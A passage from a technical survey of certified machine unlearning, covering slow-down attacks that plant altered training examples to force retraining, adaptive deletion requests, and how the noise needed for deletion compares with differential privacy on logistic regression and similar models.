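Of the protections in the table, adding noise at a high regularisation strength sacrifices the least accuracy. At λ = 10^−2, raising σ from 1 to 10 leaves accuracy at 0.926 and multiplies the interval by nearly 9 without an attack and by more than 10 under attack. The penalty holds the weights so firmly that the noise hardly moves them, while the budget grows in proportion to σ. At λ = 10^−3, the same increase in σ lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raises the interval under attack from 0.22 to 8.15. Marchant and colleagues did not test σ above 10, so the table does not show how much more noise the model could tolerate at λ = 10^−2.

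At σ = 10, accuracy rises with λ from 0.919 to 0.954, then falls to 0.926. As on the Adult data, a stronger penalty at first helps by damping the noise, then becomes the main source of error. At σ = 1 there is less noise to damp, so the best λ is ten times smaller.

At σ = 10 and λ = 10^−5, the first request forced a retraining even without an attack. Marchant and colleagues do not explain this, but the likely reason is that noise lengthens the Newton steps as well as enlarging the budget. Many pixels are black in almost every 3 and 8, so little besides the penalty constrains their weights, and the noise pushes such a weight to a typical size of σ/(nλ), which is 83 at these settings. Deleting an example removes its share of the penalty, so the Newton step has to increase the size of all those weights slightly. This part of the step is proportional to σ, and the bound depends on the square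 of the step, so the bound can grow as σ² while the budget grows only as σ.

The other rows fit this explanation. Without an attack, raising σ tenfold multiplies the retrain interval by 8.7 at λ = 10^−2, by 8.0 at 10^−3 and by only 1.6 at 10^−4. Noise therefore extends the interval substantially only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the noise from inflating the weights.

Increasing λ protects against the attack but substantially reduces accuracy. At σ = 10, raising λ from 10^−3 to 10^−2 lengthens the retraining interval under attack from 8.15 to 512, but the error rate rises from 4.6% to 7.4%. The test that produced the 512 figure also used far more altered data than the others. Marchant and colleagues state that the altered digits always made up less than 1% of the training set, yet their list of settings gives 600 altered digits for this case, or 5% of 11,982. They needed that many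 to avoid running out before the first retraining. An attacker who controlled 1% of the data, about 120 digits, would probably not have forced any retraining at these settings.

### Long runs of requests

The retrain interval measures only the time to the first retraining. In a second set of experiments, Marchant and colleagues planted 500 altered digits (4% of the data), had the attacker delete all of them, and counted the share of requests that forced a retraining. If deleting each altered digit brought retraining closer by as much as in the first experiment, this share would be about 1/(interval + 1). The last column shows this estimate.

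| σ | λ | Requests forcing retraining, no attack | Requests forcing retraining, attack | Share implied by the first experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10^−5 | 21.7% | 27.4% | 93% |
| 1 | 10^−4 | 16.3% | 37.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 10^−3 | 5.65% | 53.6% | 82% |
| 1 | 10^−2 | 0.40% | 1.88% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10^−5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10^−4 | 9.67% | 26.8% | 79% |
| 10 | 10^−3 | 0.66% | 7.69% | 11% |
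| 10 | 10^−2 | 0% | 0.13% | 0.2% |

At small λ, the long-run effect of the attack is much weaker than the first experiment suggests. With σ = 1 and λ = 10^−4, deleting the first experiment's single altered digit always forced a retraining, but with 500 altered digits, only 38% of the deletions did. This may be because the model partly learns to fit altered digits when there are many of them, which shortens their gradients, and because they add curvature in the directions where the attacker needs the objective to be flat. At λ = 10^−2 the two experiments nearly agree, because the stronger penalty already adds curvature in every direction.

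The attack also grew somewhat stronger as the requests went on. Marchant and colleagues suggest this is because each deletion brings the developer's model closer to the one the attacker designed the digits for, which was trained only on clean data.

At the speeds Guo and colleagues measured for a similar task, deleting 500 ordinary digits at the default settings would take a little over a minute, and deleting 500 altered ones would take about ten minutes. Retraining for every request would take 130 minutes, so fast deletion still saves most of the time. At σ = 1 and λ = 10^−4, deleting the 500 altered digits would take about 49 minutes, and fast deletion would lose most of its advantage. The attacker took about nine seconds to prepare the 500 digits on a single graphics processor.

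### Weaker attackers and other data

The attack does not depend on access to the developer's data. Marchant and colleagues tested a grey-box attacker who used the MNIST test digits as a substitute for the training set. The retrain interval was 7.88 on the 3s and 8s, against 8.15 for the white-box attacker, and 19.0 on all ten digits, against 18.5. The substitute came from the same source as the training data, which is the easiest case for the attacker, but keeping the training data secret gives little protection if similar data is public.

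A tighter limit on the changes weakens the attack but does not stop it. At the default settings, the interval was 131 with unchanged images. Allowing each pixel to change by 5% of the brightness range, which an inspector would struggle to see, lowered it to 82. Allowing a total change of about 4 per image lowered it to 72, and the default limit of 39 lowered it to 8.15. The default limit allows a large change, since the pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to only about 100. With no limit the interval was 3.5, but the images no longer looked like digits.

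Marchant and colleagues ran the same test on three more tasks, all at σ = 10 and λ = 10^−3. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and HAR contains motion-sensor readings from people doing six activities.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Interval, no attack | Interval, attack | Long-run share of retrainings, no attack | Long-run share of retrainings, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
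| MNIST, 3 and 8 | 0.954 | 132 | 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.867 | 71.6 | 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.756 | 119 | 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% |
| HAR | 0.838 | 42.2 | 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% |

The attack cut the interval by between 67% and 94%. Marchant and colleagues suggest that dataset size is a likely factor, since a model trained on more data depends less on any one example. The default settings also lower accuracy on harder tasks. Ordinary logistic regression classifies about 92% of MNIST images correctly across all ten digits, around five points more than this model does before any attack or deletion request.

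### Other countermeasures

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on unlearning systems and the defences against them, but its table of threats lists no defence against the slow-down attack. Marchant and colleagues discuss several possible defences but test none of them.

**Filtering the training data.** The developer could screen out altered examples before training, but general anomaly detection tends to miss small changes to genuine examples. A more direct filter would drop every example whose deletion would use up a large share of the budget for deletions before retraining, which the developer can estimate from the trained model. It would also limit the damage from examples that slip through. If it removed every example whose deletion would use more than five times the average amount, an attacker could shorten the interval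 between retrainings by a factor of about five at most, although the amount each deletion uses drifts as the data changes.

Unusual genuine examples also take a lot of computation to delete, and removing them would make the model worse for the people they describe.

Doubling the training data lets the same budget cover about twice as many deletions and, unlike a larger λ or σ, does not reduce accuracy. But if the extra data comes from extra users, deletion requests will probably double too, and an attacker can open more accounts.

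Marchant and colleagues list least-squares regression, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which never need retraining, as immune to the attack. Least-squares regression can be updated exactly, so it has no budget to exhaust. A developer who can accept the squared loss for a classification task therefore avoids the problem.

For other losses, the developer can take a fixed number of noisy gradient steps after each deletion request. Every example then takes the same time to delete, but Marchant and colleagues warn that an attacker might instead cause incomplete deletion or leave the model in an unpredictable state. They also doubt that the method could keep its guarantee indefinitely.

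A later paper, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026), partly answers that doubt. It proves that with an objective like the one used here, a fixed number of steps per deletion can be enough for any number of requests. The noise stays bounded and the loss of accuracy levels off. The noise depends on how many records a request covers, the required privacy level and the earlier requests, but not on the content of the records, so deleting an altered example takes no more noise or computation than deleting an ordinary one. The drawback is that every deletion needs enough noise to hide the most influential record the loss allows, whereas the method of Guo and colleagues counts only the error from each example's own removal step towards the limit that triggers retraining.

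Coordinated deletion requests also weaken the guarantee, which compares the released model with the one that would exist if the person requesting deletion had never contributed data, with all earlier deletions unchanged. This comparison is fair only if requests do not influence each other. If a group of people leave together, the developer has to certify their deletions jointly, which takes more noise. In tests on handwriting, where each request deleted all of one writer's characters, independent requests received the certified level of protection, but coordinated requests certified separately sometimes received less.

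Methods that take a fixed number of steps can also be slow. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, prove that 4κ ln(ε_dp/ε_dd) noisy gradient steps are enough for a deletion. Here κ is the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to λ, ε_dp is the privacy level for people who stay in the data, and ε_dd is the stricter level for people who leave. If ε_dd is a tenth of ε_dp, logistic regression needs about 2,300 passes over the data at λ = 0.001 and 240 at λ = 0.01. Marchant and colleagues capped their solver at 1,000 iterations for a full retraining. At λ = 0.001, a method immune to the attack may therefore need more computation for every request than the attacker could force.

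The simplest improvement, which Marchant and colleagues do not mention, is to correct the oversized constants in Guo and colleagues' bound. This would tighten the bound and, at the default settings, raise the interval under attack from about 8 to about 40.

The attack works because the developer answers each request immediately. If the developer instead collects requests over the month that the GDPR normally allows and retrains once for the whole batch, the attacker can force only one retraining a month, however many accounts they control. A developer who has to act within minutes, or whose model takes days to train, does not have this option.

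Marchant and colleagues expect that attackers could extend the method to other certified algorithms for strongly convex objectives. They think a clustering algorithm with fast deletion is also vulnerable, but harder to attack.

### Requests that damage accuracy

Deletion requests can also make the model less accurate. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes an attack on approximate unlearning in which the attacker contributes harmless-looking, unperturbed data, and the model becomes less useful once the developer unlearns it. The unlearning method causes this loss, so exact retraining would avoid it.

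Retraining does not help if the people who leave supplied the most useful data. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching an accuracy of about 88%. They then deleted 9,000 of the photographs in batches of 1,000, retraining from scratch after each batch.

| How the requesters chose photographs | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
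| --- | --- |
| At random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable first, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again after every batch | 62.7% |

Here a photograph's value is an estimate of how much it contributes to accuracy. The large gap between the last two rows comes from better planning rather than from watching the model change. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that if the developer retrains from scratch, requesters who know the whole training set gain nothing from seeing the intermediate models, because they could work out the best set of deletions in advance. In practice, such an attack would take detailed knowledge of the data and the cooperation of more than a third of the contributors.

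Requesters who knew only their own data did no more harm than random ones. The harm also depended on the unlearning method, and accuracy fell only slightly with SCRUB, which adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it. Most evaluations of unlearning delete random examples, so they miss this kind of damage.

### Requests chosen after seeing the published model

The slow-down attack forces retraining by using up the certificate's removal budget, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on what the developer has published, because most proofs of certified removal assume that people choose their deletions independently of the randomness in training.

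Real requests often violate this assumption. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, after which those people ask for deletion. Such requests are called adaptive. Gupta and colleagues were the first to study them explicitly, and Cianfarani and Cohen note that definitions that ignore them remain popular.

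Gupta and colleagues show the failure on SISA, which divides the training data at random into parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. If people choose their deletion requests in advance, the resulting models have exactly the same distribution as they would after full retraining.

Their counterexample uses a dataset that contains two copies of every example and is split into three parts. The models memorise their examples and give no useful answer on anything else.

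1. The vote is right about an example only if its two copies are in different parts, because then two of the three models know the answer. This is the case for about two thirds of the examples.
2. An attacker who sees the predictions requests the deletion of exactly those examples.
3. Each remaining example has both copies in the same part, so only one model knows the answer, and the vote is wrong on every one of them.
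4. Full retraining would divide the data afresh and get about two thirds of the remaining examples right.

These two outcomes are easy to tell apart, so no certificate holds at any useful ε. Gupta and colleagues also tested a more realistic version of the attack with neural networks on three image datasets. They guessed which part contained each training example by finding the model most confident of the correct label, then deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the parts. The models trained on those parts became less accurate than the others more often than they would have after full retraining. Adding a modest amount of noise in training stopped the attack and slightly reduced accuracy.

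Their general fix is to hide the random choices made in training. They prove that a certificate for requests fixed in advance extends to adaptive requests, with weaker parameters, if everything the developer publishes is differentially private with respect to those choices. The privacy guarantee needs to cover only this randomness, not the people in the training data. In the SISA case, the developer hides the random division of the data by keeping the separate models secret and adding noise to the vote for each prediction.

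Each prediction then reveals a little about the division, so the repair has its own privacy budget. If each prediction is ε′-private and the total may reach ε, the developer has to retrain after about ε²/(8ε′² ln(1/δ)) predictions. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = 10^−10, that is 1,357 predictions. An attacker could exhaust this budget by using the service, without planting any data. Gupta and colleagues warn that the constants in their theorem are too large to give useful guarantees in most realistic settings.

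They count the method of Guo and colleagues among those already safe against adaptive requests, on the grounds that such methods are deterministic or draw their randomness after the request arrives. But the algorithm in the 2020 paper draws b during the initial training and reuses it until the next retraining. Someone who knows the training data can calculate b from the published weights and choose a request based on it. Suppose a person asks for deletion only if the first entry of b is above 2σ, which happens 2.3% of the time. Whenever that person asks, the updated model always has this unusual noise, while a retrained model has it 2.3% of the time. The ratio is about 44, and the limit at ε = 1 is 2.72.

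In this example the request reveals only noise, so it harms the formal guarantee more than anyone's privacy. Shang and colleagues remove this particular dependence by drawing fresh noise for every release.

Chourasia and Shah found a deeper problem that affects even exact retraining. In their example, the "model" is the sum of its records, each of which is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The database contains −2, 2 and one private record that is either −1 or 1. After the sum is published, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion if the sum is negative. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does.

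| Private record | Published sum | Who leaves | Sum after exact retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react can work out the deleted private record from the final sum alone. The developer deleted the record perfectly, but other people's decisions to stay or leave depended on it, so the set of people who stayed still reveals it. Something similar could happen if a model exposed one member of a community and many others left in response. The retrained model would then represent that community poorly, which would hint that the first person belonged to it.

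Chourasia and Shah therefore stop using retraining as the standard of comparison. They instead require the updated model to be hard to distinguish from some random result that does not depend on the deleted record, even indirectly through other people's requests. They prove that no method can meet this standard against adaptive requests unless it also protects the records that remain in the data.

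They also prove that such protection is enough. If a method has a deletion guarantee of ε_dd for requests fixed in advance, and also gives the remaining records differential privacy at level ε_dp, its guarantee against people who have seen p earlier versions of the model is ε_dd + pε_dp. (Both levels use Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes such sums simple.) With ε_dp = 0.1 and 20 earlier versions, adaptive requests add 2 to the bound. So a developer who updates the model often has to add enough noise in training to give strong privacy to everyone in the data, including people who never ask for deletion.

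## How much noise deletion needs compared with differential privacy

A developer who trains with enough noise to protect everyone in the data may not have to change the model when someone asks for deletion. They can remove the record from the database and leave the weights alone, which Heinzler and colleagues call passive unlearning. Passive unlearning needs more noise than methods that correct the weights, and several results show how much more.

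### Deleting by doing nothing

If the developer does nothing in response to a deletion request, the model is still the one trained on the full dataset D. The condition for certified removal then becomes the condition for differential privacy, so an (ε, δ)-differentially private model already meets it for any single example.

Doing nothing in response to a deletion request avoids releasing a second model. It also lets the developer discard the training set once training ends, whereas retraining needs that data and a Newton update needs at least a summary of it. Huang and Canonne (2023) point out in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that a company that keeps its training data indefinitely risks losing it in a breach.

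The guarantee weakens as more people leave. Removing two people from D takes two steps, and each step can change a probability by a factor of e^ε. For k people the factor is e^(kε), and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), a rule called group privacy. Huang and Canonne prove that the same rule holds for deletions made one after another by methods that leave the model unchanged when nobody requests a deletion.

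The table shows what happens to a model that starts with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The last column is the confidence an observer can reach that the deleted people were in the data, starting from even odds and ignoring δ. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, quote the figures for ε = 2 and ε = 5.

| People deleted | ε | δ | Observer's greatest confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
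| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0004 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0086 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 10 | above 1 | no limit |

A developer who expects m deletions has to train with a privacy parameter of about ε/m per person. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation σ has to grow roughly in proportion to m.

### Two deletions or 132

Certified removal and objective perturbation put the same noise vector b in the training objective, so their noise levels can be compared directly in the MNIST experiments on the slow-down attack. Marchant and colleagues used σ = 10 and λ = 0.001 by default, with ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and 11,982 images of 3s and 8s. For this ε and δ, the theorem of Kifer and colleagues requires nλ ≥ 0.5 and σ ≥ √(8 ln 20,000 + 4) = 9.12 for differential privacy. The default settings satisfy both conditions, with nλ = 12 and σ = 10.

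So the model was already differentially private, and the developer could have met the first deletion request by doing nothing. This assumes that training reaches the exact minimum and that a retrained model would keep the same total penalty nλ. A second deletion would need ε = 0.5 per person, for which the theorem requires σ of about 19.

The tighter analysis by Redberg and colleagues improves this only slightly. One deletion needs σ of about 3.4, and σ = 10 gives ε = 0.32 for one person, so group privacy covers two deletions at ε = 1. No analysis that applies to every loss with gradients of length up to 1 can certify more than three deletions at σ = 10, because four deletions under the linear loss need σ of about 12.7. With Newton updates, the same noise was enough for 132 deletions on average.

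Under differential privacy, the noise has to hide a training point's whole gradient, which can have length up to 1, whereas for deletion it only has to hide the gradient left over after a Newton update, which is bounded at about 0.017 for an ordinary digit. The removal budget of 2.28 covers two full gradients or about 132 of these leftover gradients.

The regularisation strength also affects the two methods differently. The table gives the number of deletions at σ = 10, using the tighter analysis for the middle column.

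| λ | Deletions by doing nothing | Mean number with Newton updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1,640 |

A stronger penalty shrinks the residual left by a Newton update, but not the gradient that noise must mask for differential privacy. Once nλ is large enough to control the curvature term, the passive developer can raise λ further to get a more accurate model with the same noise, but can handle hardly any more deletions.

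The passive guarantee is smaller, but it holds for any two people, including an attacker with a specially designed image, and the developer knows it in advance. The figure of 132 is an average over randomly chosen digits. It fell to about 8 under attack, which is still more than the two people the passive guarantee covers.

### Deletion capacity

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) turned this comparison into a general theory in *Remember What You Want to Forget*. They judge a model by its expected loss on new cases instead of its loss on the training data. A method's deletion capacity is the largest number m such that it can delete any m examples while satisfying (ε, δ)-certified removal and keeping the expected loss within a tolerance α of the best possible.

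Their own method takes one Newton step, as Guo and colleagues do, but adds Gaussian noise to the weights after the step instead of to the objective before training. In general, private training guarantees the deletion of only about n/√d examples, where d is the number of weights. The Newton method guarantees about n/d^(1/4). At d = 784 the second is about five times as large as the first, and at d = 10,000 it is ten times as large. (Both expressions leave out constants, so only the ratio means much.)

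The two exponents follow from how far the weights can be from the retrained ones. Suppose the loss has gradients of length at most L and a second derivative that changes at a rate of at most M.

1. If the developer does nothing, m deletions leave the weights up to mL/(nλ) from the retrained ones. After a Newton step, the distance is at most m²L²M/(2n²λ³).
2. In both cases, the noise on each weight must be proportional to that distance, so the length of the whole noise vector is proportional to the distance times √d.
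3. Keeping the noise vector below a fixed length means keeping √d · m/n below a constant when doing nothing, and √d · (m/n)² below a constant after a Newton step. Solving for m gives n/√d and n/d^(1/4).

The Newton method depends more on λ because the bound on its distance contains 1/λ³, while the bound for leaving the model unchanged contains 1/λ. When one example is deleted from a logistic regression trained on 12,000, the Newton step has the smaller worst-case bound only if λ is above about 0.002. In practice the step usually helps at smaller λ too, but the worst-case bound doesn't guarantee it.

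Huang and Canonne found the exact capacity of methods that keep nothing except the trained model. For convex losses with gradients of length at most 1, it is proportional to

nεα / √(d ln(1/δ))

and for strongly convex losses α becomes √α. With a tolerance of 0.01, strong convexity therefore multiplies the capacity by ten, constants aside. Private training reaches both figures, and no other method of this kind can do better. Any improvement on privacy has to come from side information, meaning whatever the developer stores about the data besides the model. For the method of Sekhari and colleagues this includes a d × d matrix of second derivatives.

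An average shows why side information matters. The average of 0, 0 and 3 is 1, and so is the average of 300 records that include a 3 and add up to 300. Deleting the 3 changes the first average to 0 and the second to 0.993, so the old average and the deleted record alone are not enough to work out the new average. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves this kind of limit for several standard learning algorithms. It concludes that models designed to delete records without stored data may have to memorise more about that data than ordinarily trained models do. A developer who wants to discard the training set and still delete records can therefore add noise, as private training does, or use a model that carries more information about the data.

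Later work removed the capacity's dependence on d. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) starts from the trained weights, continues training on the retain set and then adds noise. It gives a capacity of at least n√α when the deleted examples come from the same distribution as the rest.

### The best accuracy any method can reach

In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) found and corrected a mistake in the accuracy proof of that earlier work. The corrected rate still doesn't depend on d. They also worked out the smallest excess loss (expected loss above the best possible) that any certified method can guarantee after m deletions. The last column of the table evaluates each formula at n = 12,000, m = 100, d = 784 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

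| Method | Excess loss for δ = 0 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private training, no update | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 43 |
| Newton step, then noise | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0031 |
| Retraining | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.00015 |
| Best possible | 1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.00015 |

The value of 43 only means that private training with δ = 0 guarantees nothing here. Allowing δ > 0 replaces d² with d, up to a logarithmic factor, as in Huang and Canonne's result. This lowers the value to about 0.05, which is still about 350 times the value for retraining. Allowing δ > 0 does not help deletion to a comparable extent, because the lower bound in the last row holds for any δ up to 1/5.

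The term 1/n is the ordinary error from learning on a finite sample. The term (m/n)² appears because the requesters may choose which examples are deleted, and a retrained model is fitted to whatever remains. This term is larger than 1/n when m exceeds √n, or about 110 deletions here.

The best possible method is more accurate than retraining only when ε is much larger than d. At d = 784 and ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.997. At the values of ε that people use for privacy, no method can be noticeably more accurate than retraining, so fast deletion can only save computing time.

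The method that reaches the bound at very large ε, in the hundreds, hardly performs deletion in the ordinary sense. When there is no deletion request, it usually releases a point close to the trained solution, but occasionally picks one at random from a ball wide enough to contain every solution that m extra examples could have produced. After a deletion, it usually releases a point close to the old solution, which was trained on the deleted examples. The guarantee allows this because retraining could have produced the same point through the occasional random release, with a probability no more than e^ε times smaller.

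For general losses, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of κ, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. The method also needs about κn gradient evaluations per request, so it doesn't save computation compared with retraining. Regehr and colleagues leave open whether a method can reach the same accuracy without a full pass over the data, or with limited storage.

### Noise for the data that stay

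The accuracy figures for private training come from global sensitivity, the largest shift that any dataset allows. Heinzler and colleagues show that deletion needs less. They define the retain sensitivity of a computation f at a retain set R as

RS(R) = the largest ||f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)|| over all sets Z of at most m examples

The retained data stay fixed, and only the examples that might have been deleted vary. For passive unlearning, f is training, and for methods that correct the weights, f is training followed by the correction.

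If ages can range from 0 to 100, the median age of a group has a global sensitivity of 50. For example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 is 0, and adding another person aged 100 moves it to 50, the average of the middle two ages. But if the retained people are 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, adding one person can move the median by at most 0.5. Deletion then needs only enough noise to hide a shift of 0.5, a hundredth of the noise needed for the global sensitivity.

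The proof is short. The developer has stored the whole dataset, and receives a request to delete U.

1. The developer works out the retain set R by removing U, and computes RS(R). Someone retraining on R alone would compute the same number.
2. Both then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = RS(R) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε to their result.
3. Before the noise, the two results differ by at most RS(R), because U is one of the sets Z in the definition.
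4. Two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and centres no further apart than RS(R), are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable at this σ. This is the standard result for Gaussian noise.

The noise can't be much smaller either, because if some set Z shifts the result by much more than σ, an observer can tell the two cases apart.

Differential privacy can't use the same trick, because the two datasets it compares have different noise levels. Suppose the ages are 40, 40, 40, 100 and 100. The median is 40, and adding a person aged 100 would move it to 70, so the noise has to hide a shift of 30. If the data also includes a sixth person aged 40, no single addition can move the median, so the noise drops to zero. An output of exactly 40 would then reveal that the sixth person was there. In a deletion, the sixth person is either in the retain set, where certified removal doesn't have to hide them, or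 among the deleted, in which case both outputs being compared use the noise level of the other five.

Heinzler and colleagues explain that, under the standard definition, the noise can't be based only on the shift that the actual deleted examples cause. The noise level would then depend on U, and someone retraining on R has never seen U and couldn't reproduce that level.

### The curvature that the data supply

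For a regularised model, retain sensitivity replaces the guaranteed curvature λ with the curvature that the objective actually has on the retain set, λ_R. The bound on the shift falls from mL/(nλ) to mL/(nλ_R). For logistic regression with features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most 1,

λ_R ≥ λ + 0.197 · s

where s is the smallest eigenvalue of (1/n)XᵀX, and X is the matrix of retained feature vectors. To find s, take the direction in which the retained examples have the smallest squared scores on average; s is that average. The factor 0.197 is the logistic loss's second derivative at a score of 1, the largest score these limits allow. For the squared loss, the factor is 1.

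Heinzler and colleagues report s for four kinds of data, most with 10,000 examples. The last two columns follow from the formula and give the factor by which the required noise falls.

| Data | s | Reduction at λ = 0.0001 | Reduction at λ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, reduced to 15 features | 0.0251 | 50 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, reduced to 50 features | 0.0002 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Californian census incomes | 0.0048 | 10 | 1.1 |
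| Wine quality (1,599 examples) | 0.0007 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The gain is large only when λ is small and the data vary in every direction. With λ = 0, the global bound is infinite, but the retain bound can still be finite. A single direction without variation removes the gain. Many pixels in the original MNIST images are always black, so s is practically zero and λ_R is practically equal to λ. To avoid this, Heinzler and colleagues multiplied the images by a fixed random matrix that reduced them to between 15 and 50 features.

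The Newton step benefits more because its error bound contains 1/λ³. Its noise falls by a factor of (λ_R/λ)³, so ten times the curvature cuts the noise a thousandfold. Gradient-based deletion benefits in two ways, since the old weights start closer to the retrained ones and each step closes a larger share of the gap.

To measure accuracy, they trained logistic regression to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and certified every deletion at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−9. At small λ, models with noise set by global sensitivity were often close to random guessing. With noise set by retain sensitivity, accuracy came close to that of exact retraining. But in 50 dimensions with the squared loss and a small λ, even this smaller noise ruined the model's accuracy after 1,000 gradient steps, as the value of s for that case suggests. The baseline also uses the reduced images, so the comparison doesn't count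 any accuracy lost in the reduction.

These results also help a developer who doesn't update the model after deletions. Suppose a model already has Gaussian noise that gives every person a privacy level of ε_DP, and retain sensitivity is at most a fraction C of global sensitivity. Then the model satisfies certified removal for m deletions at ε = mCε_DP. On the census data at λ = 0.0001, C is about a tenth, so ten deletions use no more ε than one deletion does under plain group privacy. This guarantee requires checking C for the data that remain.

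Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to compute the quantity needed for that check (the smallest curvature, or the spacing around the median) without work comparable to retraining. This looks manageable for a linear model with a few dozen features. The developer can store XᵀX, subtract the deleted example's share and recompute the smallest eigenvalue, which takes time proportional to d³ regardless of the dataset's size. It is much harder with many thousands of features. Heinzler and colleagues also leave open how little side information is enough, since their proof assumes that the developer keeps the entire retain set.

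### Is λ a defence setting?

Heinzler and colleagues do not accept raising λ as a way to reduce the noise that deletion needs. They treat λ as a "fixed modeling choice" because developers tune it for test accuracy. Tuning often selects a small λ, where noise based on global sensitivity is largest. On this view, the right response is to find methods that work at small λ.

Some of the earlier experiments support them. Without noise, the best λ for accuracy on the Adult census data was 10^−7, and in the slow-down experiments the λ that protected the developer best had a much higher error rate than the default. Raising λ beyond its best value for accuracy gives the developer more protection but makes the model less accurate.

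But the value of λ that gives the best accuracy rises with the noise in the training objective, as it did on both Adult and MNIST. For a given amount of noise, increasing λ up to that value improves both accuracy and deletion.

The position of Heinzler and colleagues fits their own setting better, because they train without noise and add it only at deletion. Most of their users would see a noise-free model tuned at a small λ. But if deletion requests arrive every week, nearly every released model carries noise, and a developer should tune λ for the noisy models too. Even when λ is tuned without considering the noisy models, the best value is not always small. In the depth-prediction experiment of Benarroch and colleagues, tuning on validation images gave λ = 0.1.

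The two views also lead to different choices for high-dimensional data. Where some direction has almost no variation, as with raw pixels, λ is the only source of curvature the developer can rely on. The developer then has to choose between raising λ and discarding features, either of which can reduce accuracy. For data with a few well-spread features, a developer who uses retain sensitivity does not need a large λ.

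### Measuring the privacy loss of one person

Retain sensitivity still covers the worst example that could have been deleted. Most examples are far from the worst. Redberg and Wang worked out how much objective perturbation reveals about one particular person, given the dataset and the weights that the developer released. For a model whose loss depends only on the score, the privacy loss is at most

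−ln(1 − h · xᵀH⁻¹x) + ||g||²/(2σ²) + |b·g|/σ²

x is the person's feature vector, g is the gradient of their loss at the released weights, h is the second derivative of that loss, and H is the Hessian of n times the objective. The first term measures leverage, meaning how much the fit depends on this person because few others are like them. The other two terms measure how badly the model predicts this person's label.

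With the MNIST settings above (σ = 10 and nλ = 12), an example that the model classifies correctly with a score of 2 has a gradient of length at most 0.12. Its privacy loss is about 0.02 in a typical draw of the noise, and above 0.055 in only one draw in 10,000. An example with a score of −4, which the model gets badly wrong, has a loss of about 0.10 in a typical draw and up to 0.39 in the rare one. The theorem of Kifer and colleagues assigns both of them ε = 1. (Redberg and Wang restate that theorem with a formula for σ that is really the formula for σ². Anyone who uses it as printed would set σ to 83 instead of 9.12.)

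They illustrated the formula on a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points in two dimensions. When the released model was accurate, the points nearest the boundary between the classes had the largest losses, because of their leverage. As they rotated the model away from the right answer, the badly predicted points came to have the largest losses instead.

For most people, then, doing nothing gives a much better deletion guarantee than the stated ε. But the developer can't safely tell people their own privacy loss, because it depends on everyone else's data. Redberg and Wang give the example of a count released with Gaussian noise, where the true count is 0 and the released value is 0.1. Someone who knows they are not in the data and learns their own privacy loss can narrow the true count to two candidates, 0 and −0.8. Counts are whole numbers, so they can tell it is 0 despite the noise.

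Their remedy is to publish a noisy function that people can apply to their own data to get an upper bound on their loss. The function is differentially private and, for linear models, its accuracy does not depend on the number of features or the size of the dataset. They report that publishing it adds little or nothing to the privacy loss. A developer who used these figures to decide which deletion requests need a model update would face the same problem, because the decision would depend on private data.

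### Setting the noise for one deletion

Redberg and Wang keep the noise fixed and measure the loss. Benarroch and colleagues fix ε and δ instead, and choose the noise for each request. The developer trains with T gradient steps and, after a request, takes K further steps on the retain set, adding noise at each one. The method depends on tracking how far the example to be deleted has pushed the weights:

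1. At training step k, example i moves the weights by Δ_k, which is the step size η times the length of the example's gradient.
2. Each later step shrinks the gap between training with and without the example by a factor c, which is 1 − ηnλ for ridge regression. An early push therefore counts for less than a recent one.
3. The developer keeps one running total per example, multiplying it by c and adding Δ_k at every step.
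4. At deletion, the K extra steps shrink the total by c^K, and the noise is proportional to what remains.

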